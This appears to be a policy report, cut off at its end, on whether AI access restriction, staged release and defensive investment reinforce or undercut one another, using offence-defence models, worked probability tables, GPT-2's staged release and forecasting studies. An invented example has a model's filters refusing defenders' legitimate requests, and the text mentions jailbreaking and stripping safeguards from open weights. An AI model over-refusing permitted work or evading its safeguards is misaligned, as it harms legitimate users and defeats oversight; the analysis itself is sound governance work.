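# Do AI governance measures work better together? Interaction effects in models of attack and defence

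## How governance measures change the balance between attackers and defenders

An AI model that can find security flaws in a program is useful both to the people who maintain the program and to the people who want to break into it. Governments and AI developers therefore look for ways to let powerful models help defenders more than attackers. They often combine several measures, such as limiting who may use a model, releasing it to some groups before others, and paying for defensive work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this approach as defence-in-depth, which means layering independent safeguards so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. If the measures are not independent, and one changes how well another works, a bundle (two or more measures in force at the same time) may achieve more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

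Governance measures are meant to shift the offence-defence balance. The term comes from the study of war, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use it informally for the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. They add that there are many such balances, each tied to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. The same AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. Most of the recent formal work on AI and this balance concerns cybersecurity.

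### Why the defender's task is longer

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw. An attacker who finds a flaw unknown to the software's makers (a "zero-day") can exploit it, while a maintainer who finds the same flaw can fix it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes both uses of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every stage of a simulated break-in to a computer network. Mozilla, which had early access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

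After finding a flaw, an attacker has to build one working exploit and use it, whereas a defender has to write a repair (a patch), test that it breaks nothing else, ship it, and wait for users to install it. Shipping the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the new version of the program with the old one to find the flaw.

Landolt and colleagues used five security-expert personas, all running on the language model GPT-5.1, to estimate from benchmark results how likely each of these steps is to succeed in a given week with the help of various AI models. The estimates are informed guesses, not measurements. A step with a weekly success chance of κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. If both sides use Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 weeks to find a flaw and 1/0.26 weeks to build the exploit, about 7 weeks in total. The defender needs 1/0.31 weeks to find the flaw, 1/0.31 weeks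 to write the patch, 1/0.37 weeks to test it and one more week to ship it, about 10 weeks in total. Installation then takes another nine weeks, because Landolt and colleagues treat the software sector's average repair time of 63 days as the time a patch takes to reach every machine.

The same sum with their rates for GPT-4o, a much weaker model, gives about 39 weeks for the attacker and 35 for the defender. The attacker finishes first only with Claude Opus 4.5, in roughly 14 weeks against the defender's 15. These sums ignore the route through the shipped patch and how each side divides its effort between several flaws. So the defender's longer list of steps does not by itself put the attacker ahead. On these estimates, giving both sides a better model shortens the attacker's wait by more than the defender's, and it does not shorten the nine weeks of installation.

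The number of flaws matters as well as time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that a defender must try to find every flaw, because an attacker can use any that the defender misses.

### What each measure changes

Access restriction changes who has the capability. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes controls on use (who may use the system, and for what) from controls on modification and reproduction, which keep users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the controls on use. Both are easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers and users reach it through an interface. The developer can then watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw a function that turns out to be dangerous. With open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, a user can train the safeguards away and share the result, and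 nobody can recall the copies. Partial restrictions tend to fail. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes for that code online.

Staged release changes when people get the capability. A developer releases the model to successive groups, or in successive versions, and uses the time in between to watch for misuse and study possible harms. The stage most relevant to the balance between attackers and defenders is the defender-first window, when selected defenders have a model that is not yet public. A stage can end early if the model leaks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

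Defensive investment is the money, staff and tools that go into finding and fixing vulnerabilities and withstanding attacks. It changes how fast defenders turn the capability into protection, and it is the only one of the three measures that fixes vulnerabilities.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives each of these effects its own quantity. Restriction holds a group back only until it obtains a substitute, meaning a comparable model acquired through theft, a rival's release, independent development or some other route. Groups find substitutes at a rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ. The defender-first window has a length τ. Selected defenders turn their early access into working protection at a deployment rate μ, which takes them 1/μ on average. They gain an exclusive head start only if their protection is running before the public release and before the attackers have found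 a substitute. If deployment takes six months on average and its rate is constant, as Commey assumes, a three-month window would close before the work was finished about six times in ten, even if no attacker found a substitute. In this simplest form of interaction between two measures, the value of a longer window depends on the speed of deployment, and the value of faster deployment depends on the length of the window.

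### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early trial of staged release concerned machine-written text rather than software flaws. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. It released the 124-million-parameter version that month, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Each public stage made a larger model available to everyone, but four research partners could study the larger versions early, some looking at misuse and some at ways to detect machine-written text, so OpenAI was using all three measures together on a small scale.

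Substitutes appeared quickly. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show how easy it was. Defence went less well. OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but the one it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse up to that point, but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups are hard to observe.

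Researchers disagreed at the time about whether the staged release was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review reported. Little misuse was visible over nine months, but this does not show who was right, since one would expect the same result whether the staging worked or the model was never very dangerous.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, questioned OpenAI's use of delayed release, an idea borrowed from computer security. People who find a software flaw often warn the maker before they tell the public, which gives the maker time to fix it. A patch is usually quick to write, removes the flaw completely and spreads easily, but there is no patch for convincing fake text. They argue that whether disclosure favours defence depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether defenders can absorb it,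 whether a good fix exists and how easily that fix spreads. These factors favour defenders in software but not in many other fields, so a result about release windows in cybersecurity may not carry over to biology, for example.

### How models represent the contest

An offence-defence model specifies the players, the actions available to each, and the outcome of every combination of those actions. These models differ most in how freely the players can react.

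Garfinkel and Dafoe take each side's effort as given and model the outcome of a single round. In their model of software flaws, a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A at random and the defender finds D. On average, the attacker then holds A(N − D)/N flaws that the defender has missed. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker ends up with 1.6 usable flaws on average. This rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. Growing investment on both sides therefore favours attack at first and defence later, but as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* observes, companies have to make the investment.

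A strategic response is a change in behaviour that occurs because a measure is in force, and it can greatly alter the result. A small game in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) illustrates this. An attacker pays a cost to attack and gains a benefit if the attack succeeds, while a defender can pay for protection that stops an attack with some probability. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack costs 4 and yields a benefit of 10, and that better tools raise the probability of stopping it from 50% to 70%. An attacker who continues regardless succeeds 40% less often. An attacker who responds strategically may stop, because the expected benefit has fallen from 5 to 3 and no longer covers the cost, or may switch to a less protected target, which leaves another defender worse off.

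Commey's model lies between the two. Attackers and defenders choose how hard to look for a substitute, but neither side's choice depends on the other's. Commey describes the result as a comparison of policy outcomes and leaves a full strategic analysis to later work.

Landolt and colleagues go further and use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move first, anticipating how the others will respond once they see it. Here the AI developer moves first. It can release a new model to everyone at once, give defenders a head start of some number of weeks, or withhold the model from both sides. Attacker and defender then play up to 48 weekly rounds over as many as three flaws. Landolt and colleagues solve the game from the last round backwards to find each side's best play under each release policy, and the developer picks the policy that leaves defenders best off after subtracting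 a penalty for delay. A longer head start therefore changes how the two sides play as well as the tools they hold. However, installation proceeds at 11% of machines a week whatever anyone does, so the game can't represent defensive investment at that stage.

### Six factors that depend on one another

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, offer a map of the whole territory in place of a calculation. They start from the view that AI technology is largely neutral between attack and defence, although attack is often easier because it takes less coordination, and they name six factors that tip a system one way or the other:

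- raw capability potential: what the system can do, across how many fields and how well
- accessibility and control: who may use it as it stands, and at what price
- adaptability: how easily someone can modify it or transfer its abilities to another model
- proliferation, diffusion and release methods: how it spreads
- safeguards and mitigations: refusals, filters, monitoring and audits
- sociotechnical context: regulation, international tension, public awareness and the state of infrastructure

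Staged release belongs under the fourth heading and access restriction mainly under the second. Defensive investment has no heading of its own. The last heading is the closest, although Corsi and colleagues say elsewhere that effective defence needs more resources and coordination than attack.

Corsi and colleagues stress that the factors influence one another. Open models spread faster than closed ones, and a model that users can easily modify is harder to safeguard. Some factors can also act as bottlenecks. Strong safeguards can limit offensive uses of even a very capable system. Tight access control can limit a system's potential whatever its other properties, but Corsi and colleagues say that it limits offensive and defensive applications alike, which is awkward for a measure that is supposed to favour one side. The taxonomy doesn't estimate the size of these interactions, so a regulator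 cannot use it to judge whether a given restriction hinders attackers more than defenders. Corsi and colleagues leave measurement to future work and suggest network maps of the factors, simulations with artificial agents, and case studies.

It is not yet known whether staged release, access restriction and defensive investment together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects, less, or the same. This difference is called the interaction effect. One view is that access limits and defensive work reinforce each other, because delaying attackers gives defenders time for their work, which takes longer. Another is that access limits weaken defence, because well-equipped attackers find a substitute model while ordinary defenders go without. A third is that a head start helps only when defenders have the right incentives to use it, because early access leads to no repairs if the defenders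 who receive it can wait without consequence.

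## How to tell whether a bundle does more than its parts

Working out the interaction effect of two measures takes four results: the benefit with neither measure in force, with measure A alone, with measure B alone, and with both. If Y stands for the benefit, the joint effect of the bundle is Y(A,B) − Y(neither), and the separate effects are Y(A) − Y(neither) and Y(B) − Y(neither). Subtracting the separate effects from the joint effect gives

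interaction = Y(A,B) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither).

Y has to be something people want more of, such as attacks prevented. If Y counts attacks suffered, the sum has the opposite sign.

The definition also applies when regulators add measures one at a time, as they usually do. If A is already in force, the benefit of adding B is B's separate effect plus the interaction. A positive interaction can therefore make B worth adding even if it achieves little alone, and a negative one can cancel almost all of B's benefit even if it works well alone.

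Commey's formula for a defender-first window is simple enough to show all of this by hand. It gives the probability P that selected defenders have their protection running before attackers obtain a substitute model and before the public release:

P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

As before, μ is the deployment rate, λ_S is the sophisticated attackers' substitution rate and τ is the length of the window, here in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish before the attackers if the window never closed. The bracket is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

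The formula assumes that both rates are constant and that the two waiting times are independent. They would not be independent if, for example, selected defenders leaked the model, because admitting more defenders would also speed up the attackers. Commey leaves out such leaks and repairs that don't work.

### Complements

In Commey's example of an almost useless window, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ_S = 4), and the window lasts one year, so the chance of a head start is 0.110. The other results in the table are this report's own calculations, as are those in the rest of this section unless a source is named.

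Suppose defensive investment raises μ to 2.5, so deployment takes about five months, and better protection against theft and copying cuts λ_S to 1, so attackers need a year.

| Chance of a head start, one-year window | Attackers fast (λ_S = 4) | Attackers slowed (λ_S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders slow (μ = 0.5) | 0.110 | 0.259 |
| Defenders faster (μ = 2.5) | 0.384 | 0.693 |

Faster deployment alone adds 0.274 and slower attackers alone add 0.149, for a sum of 0.423. Together they add 0.583. The interaction is the difference, +0.160, and because it is positive, the measures are complements. Slowing the attackers adds about twice as much when defenders are also faster (0.309 compared with 0.149).

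### Overlapping measures

In the next table, both rates improve fourfold from where the last table ended, at μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 1. This starting point is close to Commey's illustrative baseline of 2.5 and 0.95.

| Chance of a head start, one-year window | Attackers at λ_S = 1 | Attackers slowed (λ_S = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders at μ = 2.5 | 0.693 | 0.851 |
| Defenders faster (μ = 10) | 0.909 | 0.976 |

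The separate gains are 0.216 and 0.158, which total 0.375, but the joint gain is only 0.283, so the interaction is −0.092. The bundle still beats either measure alone, so the measures overlap without conflicting. A probability cannot exceed 1, and each measure alone already closes much of the gap to 1.

So the same kinds of measure, in the same formula, can be complements from one starting point and overlap from another. For small changes and a window that never closes, the two measures are complements exactly when attackers are faster than defenders (λ_S greater than μ), and they overlap once defenders are faster. A claim that restriction and defensive investment "reinforce each other" therefore needs to specify the starting point.

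### Conflicting measures

In this formula, two measures that each change only one of the rates can never conflict. P rises with μ at any value of λ_S and falls with λ_S at any value of μ, so adding a useful measure never makes things worse. Measures can conflict only if one interferes with what the other does.

In an invented example, funding raises μ from 0.5 to 2.5, as before. A new access rule slows attackers from λ_S = 4 to 3, but it also causes the developer's filters to refuse some of the defenders' legitimate requests. Unfunded defenders hardly use the model, so their rate stays at 0.5. Funded defenders rely on it, and their rate drops from 2.5 to 1.

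| Chance of a head start, one-year window | No access rule | Access rule |
|---|---|---|
| No funding | 0.110 | 0.139 |
| Funding | 0.384 | 0.245 |

Each measure helps on its own, so a regulator who tested them separately would have approved both. Together they give 0.245, well below the 0.384 that funding achieves without the rule, and the interaction is −0.167.

### The window as a measure

The length of the window, τ, can also interact with the two rates. If τ is 0, P is 0 whatever μ is, because no one can get an exclusive head start from a model that is already public. With λ_S = 4, opening a one-year window while μ stays at 0.5 raises P from 0 to 0.110. Raising μ to 2.5 without a window leaves P at 0. Doing both raises P to 0.384, so the interaction is +0.274.

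For small changes, a longer window and faster deployment are complements only while the window is shorter than the average deployment time, 1/μ. Beyond that point they overlap, because fast defenders have usually finished before the extra time begins. Extending the window from one year to two raises P by 0.021 when μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 1, but by almost nothing when μ = 10. The attackers' rate affects the size of this interaction but not its sign.

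### The choice of scale

Whether a bundle does more than the sum of its parts depends on the units used to measure success. One alternative to probability is the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With an unlimited window, the odds of a head start are μ/λ_S. In the complements example, they begin at 0.125. Raising μ fivefold multiplies them by five, cutting λ_S to a quarter multiplies them by four, and doing both multiplies them by twenty. The effects on the logarithm of the odds therefore add exactly, and the interaction in log-odds is zero. In probability, with the same unlimited window, the interaction is +0.107. The overlapping example also has an interaction of zero in log-odds, but −0.128 in probability.

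With the one-year window, the choice of scale can change the sign of the interaction. The overlapping example has an interaction of −0.092 in probability but about +0.46 in log-odds, so someone who reported only log-odds would call these measures complements. Slowing the attackers multiplies the odds by 4 when μ = 10 but by only 2.5 when μ = 2.5, because the window often closes before the slower defenders have finished.

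The same thing happens with defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares layered safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are not fully effective alone but substantially reduce infections in combination. Suppose two independent layers each stop half of all infections. Together they stop 75%, 25 points less than the sum of their separate effects. In proportional terms the layers do not interact, since each halves whatever risk is left. Independent safeguards that work as intended therefore count as overlapping when their effect is measured in infections prevented.

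Some results hold on every scale. If a bundle does worse than its better member, changing the scale won't reverse the order, so conflict is a safer finding than complementarity. Likewise, if a measure has no effect alone but helps when combined with another, as faster deployment helps only with a window, the interaction is positive on any scale that can represent all four results (neither measure, each alone, and both).

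The right scale for deciding which measures to buy is expected harm prevented, in absolute units such as money or lives, because the measures' costs are also in absolute units. Suppose that failing to get a head start costs $100 million. In the overlapping example, slowing the attackers is worth $15.8 million alone but only $6.6 million after faster deployment, so a $10 million programme to slow them is worth buying only without faster deployment. With a long window, the programme would multiply the odds by four in both cases, so comparing odds would hide the difference. In the complements example, the same kind of measure is worth $14.9 million alone and $30.9 million after faster deployment, so at a cost of $20 million it would be worth buying only as part of the bundle.

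Probability is a good stand-in for harm only if every failure does about the same damage. In Commey's full model, a large capability gap can do disproportionately more damage than a small one, so the interaction in harm could differ from the interaction in P.

Log-odds are still useful for applying an estimate from one setting to another, because a fourfold change in speed shifts them by the same amount from any starting point, at least when the window is long. An analyst can then convert the result into expected harm at the new starting point.

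### Running a model with every combination

The most direct way to estimate an interaction is a full factorial design, which means running a model once for every combination of measures. Two measures need four runs and three need eight. The eight runs for a one-year window, faster deployment (μ from 0.5 to 2.5) and slower attackers (λ_S from 4 to 1) give a bundle worth 0.693, while the separate effects add up to only 0.110. The runs also show where the difference comes from:

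| Part of the bundle's effect | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Window alone | 0.110 |
| Faster deployment and slower attackers, alone or as a pair | 0 |
| Interaction of window and faster deployment | 0.274 |
| Interaction of window and slower attackers | 0.149 |
| Further interaction when all three are in force | 0.160 |

These figures overstate the case for bundles in general, because P counts only exclusive head starts. Defenders who get a model on the day of its public release can still protect themselves with it, but P does not include that protection.

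Published models often leave out some of the combinations. None of the release policies that Landolt and colleagues compare gives the new model to attackers alone. No developer would choose that policy, but the same situation could arise after a theft, and a full factorial design would include it. Without that case, one can't calculate how the effect of giving one side the new model depends on what the other side has.

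The number of runs needed to test every bundle doubles with each added measure. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, considered 31 possible measures against AI-driven political manipulation, from labelling rules for news publishers to media education in schools. That makes 2^31 bundles, or just over two billion. They searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best-scoring bundles and recombines them.

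The researchers score a bundle by having a language model rewrite three short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. A model fitted to ordinary people's ratings then estimates how severe and widespread the harm is before and after the rewrite. The total score combines the fall in harm with public support for the measures and the researchers' own rating of their cost.

Since the stories describe the whole bundle, the harm score could capture interactions. But the search selects bundles with high scores, and a high score does not show whether the measures helped one another or each worked well separately. Barnett and colleagues also stress that they estimate perceived harm reduction. A language model asked to write a story in which a policy applies may simply write that the policy works.

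Testing only pairs of measures takes far fewer runs. For 31 measures, it takes 497 runs: one with no measures in force, 31 with a single measure and 465 with a pair. These would show every two-way interaction, but only when no other measures are in force.

In a model with explicit equations, algebra can replace the runs. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) does this for a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI. Better governance, such as tighter access control and separation of data, reduces the loss from a breach, so the firm deploys more. The effect is larger for more capable AI, but it shrinks once the firm also spends on AI-specific defence, because part of the benefit then goes to reducing the defence it needs. The paper describes governance and deployment as complements, meaning that more of one leads the firm to choose more of the other. This concerns how much AI the firm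 deploys, so a positive interaction effect on security would need a separate proof.

### Screening a model for sensitivity

When a model has many uncertain inputs, researchers often start by checking which ones matter. A common method, named after the statistician Max Morris, changes one input by a fixed step, records how much the result moves, and repeats this from many random starting points. If the result moves by about the same amount each time, the input acts independently. If the amount varies, the input either interacts with others or has a curved effect of its own, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two. In the complements example, slowing attackers moves P by 0.149 from one starting point and 0.309 from another, a difference that would flag λ_S for a closer look.

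Commey varies thirteen inputs at once over 2,048 combinations and reports how often each release policy is best as a given input rises. For example, permanently controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. These percentages average over the other twelve inputs, so they show that misuse matters, but not whether it matters more when attackers find substitutes slowly. To test that, one would have to sort the combinations by two inputs at once. Commey does map the best policy for each pairing of misuse and how quickly attackers find substitutes, with the other inputs fixed. Controlled access is best where misuse is severe and attackers are slow to find substitutes, so the best policy depends on both inputs.

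A map of winners shows which of the four policies to choose, but it doesn't show an interaction effect, or how much two measures would add to each other. The policies exclude one another, since a developer can't keep a model under controlled access and publish its weights at the same time.

Robustness checks have a similar limit. Landolt and colleagues find that giving defenders the model first remains the best policy across the range of their estimates. This supports the choice of policy but doesn't show how much the measures interact, because a policy can remain best whether the interactions are large, small or absent.

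### Asking forecasters

If no one trusts a model enough to run it, researchers can ask people to estimate the four numbers. In the largest attempt in AI governance, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They asked participants how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

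The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that the median rose to 1.25% when experts assumed that AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed two mitigations. The first was that the most capable AI models would have closed weights and protection against jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The second was a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

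Together, the mitigations remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI adds. The summary's text gives no forecast for either one alone, so this figure doesn't show how they interact. If each alone would cut the risk by 0.2 points, they are strong complements. If each would cut it by 0.6 points, they overlap heavily. If each would lower it from 1.25% to about 0.71%, they act independently in proportional terms but overlap by about 0.24 points in absolute terms. The forecast suggests that the bundle works well, but a government that can adopt only one of the two mitigations cannot learn from it how much protection it would lose. The first mitigation is itself a bundle of closed weights and protection against jailbreaking.

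When a survey covers measures both singly and jointly, researchers need to calculate the interaction for each respondent before summarising. Suppose three experts think the benefits of two measures add up. The first expects benefits of 1 and 5, so 6 together. The second expects 5 and 1, also 6 together. The third expects 1 and 1, so 2 together. The median is 1 for each measure alone and 6 for the bundle, which looks like an interaction of +4 although no expert expects one.

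The forecasts may also be inaccurate. Most participants thought AI would not match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then tested this and found that language models had already reached that level. A randomised trial in mid-2025 measured how much language models help people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that the generalist forecasters were more accurate than the specialists. After seeing the trial's results, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. People who misjudge the effect of a single factor are unlikely to do better at estimating how a joint effect differs from two separate effects combined, because that difference is smaller and includes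 the errors of all four forecasts.

### Learning from policies already in force

The remaining approach is to compare the results where governments used measures alone with the results where they combined them. AI governance does not yet have a record that allows this comparison, but climate policy does. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) examined about 1,500 policy measures that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022.

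They started with changes in emissions rather than with policies. They searched each country's buildings, electricity, industry and transport sectors for sudden drops in emissions compared with a control group of other countries, and found 69, averaging 19.4%. They then checked which policies the country had introduced or tightened within about two years of each drop. They found at least one such policy for 63 of the drops, and two or more for about 70% of those 63.

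The OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) cites that 70% as evidence that policy mixes outperform single policies. The figure alone can't show this, because mixes would be common among the successes even if combining policies made no difference. Spread evenly, 1,500 measures come to about nine per sector in each country over 25 years. If their timing were random, about 65% of the five-year periods with any measure in them would contain two or more. Real policies cluster in some years and countries, so this is only a rough benchmark.

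The size of the drops in emissions that Stechemesser and colleagues found is better evidence. In the buildings sector, bans and phase-outs of fossil-fuel heating coincided with an average drop of about 13% when they were the only policy and about 32% when they were part of a mix. Labels and cuts to fossil-fuel subsidies appeared only in mixes. Taxation was the exception, since in every sector it did about as well alone as in a mix, or better. The suggested explanation is that a ban or standard often covers only new equipment and can lead people to use that equipment more, while a price on emissions discourages both the use of old equipment and the extra use of new equipment.

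This comparison still does not show an interaction effect, because the gap between 13% and 32% includes whatever the other policies in the mix would have achieved alone. If those policies alone would have cut emissions by 19 percentage points, there is no interaction in percentage points. The bundle is complementary only if they would have cut emissions by less. The countries that used bans alone also differ from those that used mixes. Stechemesser and colleagues say they cannot rule out that one policy dominates a mix or that another weakens it, and they call the comparison a starting point for understanding interactions.

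Britain's electricity sector shows why the effects of bundled measures are hard to separate. Emissions dropped sharply in 2015 and 2016, and earlier research attributed most of the drop to the minimum carbon price introduced in 2013. But around the same time, the government had also tightened air pollution standards, supported renewable power in several ways and announced the end of coal power. Because these measures overlapped, researchers cannot tell from the British figures alone how much each one contributed.

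The search also finds only large drops, with a minimum size of between 4.5% and 13%. A mix of measures that conflicted would probably produce no large drop and so would be left out of the comparison. An equivalent study of AI governance would need to include mixes that failed as well as those that succeeded.

It would also need far more data than exist. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that AI rules are too new and the data too fragmented for the kind of comparisons researchers can make in education, and recommends simulations in which companies and other actors adapt to each measure. Such simulations can cover combinations of measures missing from the data, but their results depend on how the actors are assumed to respond. As a start on real data, Commey proposes that release records note four dates for every model: when the developer announced it, when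 people could use it online, when its weights became available, and when each group of users had it working.

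## The case that access limits and defensive work reinforce each other

People who think access limits and defensive work reinforce each other argue that delaying attackers is valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare, and that defensive work is worth more if defenders finish it before attackers are ready.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists indefinitely. Her main reason is that although training the best model gets more expensive every year, reaching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of performance, so restricting access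 can only delay the spread of that ability.

Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Controls would become more invasive as they became less effective.

Toner proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Short, targeted restrictions can lengthen the buffer by pushing back the date when a capability becomes widely available, and better forecasting and testing can lengthen it by giving earlier warning. She suggests using the time to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, build the newest models into defensive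 software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Several of these measures don't require AI, so defenders can start on them without early access to a model.

Toner's argument implies a positive interaction effect. If restricting access only delays an attack, it prevents little in the long run unless someone strengthens the defences in the meantime. She doesn't claim the combination is sure to work. The buffer may be too short, infrastructure operators may be unable to change their practices in time, and a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

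*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar position a year earlier. It describes a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, that use does initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. "Capability-modifying" measures, such as access restriction and staged release, act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. For example, to adapt to AI-written phishing emails, a company can hide its employees' contact details, train them to spot fake messages, and plant misleading documents among the real ones in case a thief gets in.

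Bernardi and colleagues argue that restrictions on access need to be combined with adaptation, because restrictions become less practical as more organisations can afford to train powerful models. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Adaptation takes time, and they recommend staged release to provide it. They also want governments to encourage defensive uses of the newest models while widely available models are still behind.

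However, their paper also gives a reason to expect overlap. They hope that a well-adapted society could let developers publish model weights, because it could cope with the harmful uses. Restricting access would then prevent little harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly says that a model too risky to release in one society may be acceptable in another with stronger defences. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, accordingly want developers to open models only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable, and governments to invest in public and institutional readiness.

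All of this is reasoning about how the measures should work together. Evidence is scarce even for defensive work on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience against AI "uneven and largely untested".

### Differential access

Cybersecurity specialists have turned the argument into a more detailed programme called differential access. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes it as promoting AI among cyber defenders while limiting access to capabilities that could threaten national security. The institute's 2025 report on the idea gives AI developers three approaches, which they can mix:

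- Promote access, for lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases the model openly or encourages defenders to adopt it, for example with early access and lower prices for companies that make security products for power utilities.
- Manage access, for capabilities of medium or higher risk. Access comes in tiers. Makers of operating systems might get the full model, vetted researchers a version with fewer safeguards than usual, and everyone else a version that refuses dangerous requests.
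- Deny by default, for the highest risks, such as a model that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders can use it. The developer can still help others by reporting the flaws it finds or by running simulated attacks on their systems.

Even the strictest approach is therefore a bundle, because it restricts the model and still provides some defensive help.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that developers have so far been better at restricting access to models than at helping defenders. They compare limited release to a quarantine, which gives people time but doesn't cure them. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA vaccines and many elderly people did not take them, so a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. Restricting a model could likewise give defenders a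 false sense of safety while attackers' tools keep improving.

They propose three kinds of work during that time. Governments would decide which defenders need help first, giving priority to services such as water and electricity and to software that many sectors depend on. Developers, security companies and national laboratories would turn general models into tools that a hospital or water utility can use safely. Engineers would then install those tools at organisations that lack the staff to do so. The American programme UPGRADE is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospital systems, including digital copies of hospitals in which to test them.

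Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) gives another reason to pair access with skilled staff. The article supports early access for the largest software vendors because they can patch first. But it notes that models similar to Claude Mythos Preview report plausible flaws in code that is already correct, and that outsiders do not know how often Mythos Preview does so. If false alarms are common, an organisation without skilled people to check them gains much less from the model. The main early-access programmes reach few organisations that lack such staff anyway. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that the launch partners of Project Glasswing were large technology firms, and that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators appear less involved.

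Ee and Kraprayoon conclude that managed access can complement the promotion of defensive AI but cannot replace it. They use "complement" in its everyday sense. Determining whether the interaction effect is positive requires a quantitative model.

### How the release game works

Landolt and colleagues give the most explicit model of a defender-first window. They start from the custom of warning a software maker about a flaw before publishing it, which usually gives the maker 90 days to fix it. The custom protects users if attackers do not already know of the flaw, do not find it before the maker can patch it, and need time to turn a published patch into an exploit. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold, because attackers can search for flaws cheaply and the time from patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders can no longer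 count on knowing about a flaw first, and that their head start has to come from having a better AI model.

The game runs as follows:

1. The developer commits to a window of 0 to 48 weeks or to an embargo, under which neither side gets the new model.
2. Unless there is an embargo, the defender has the new model from the start. The attacker uses the previous model until the window closes and the new one after that.
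3. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The defender works towards a shipped patch and the attacker towards a working exploit. The attacker can also wait for the patch to ship and work backwards from it. An attempt succeeds at the rate estimated for that side's model, and after a failure the side can try again the next week.
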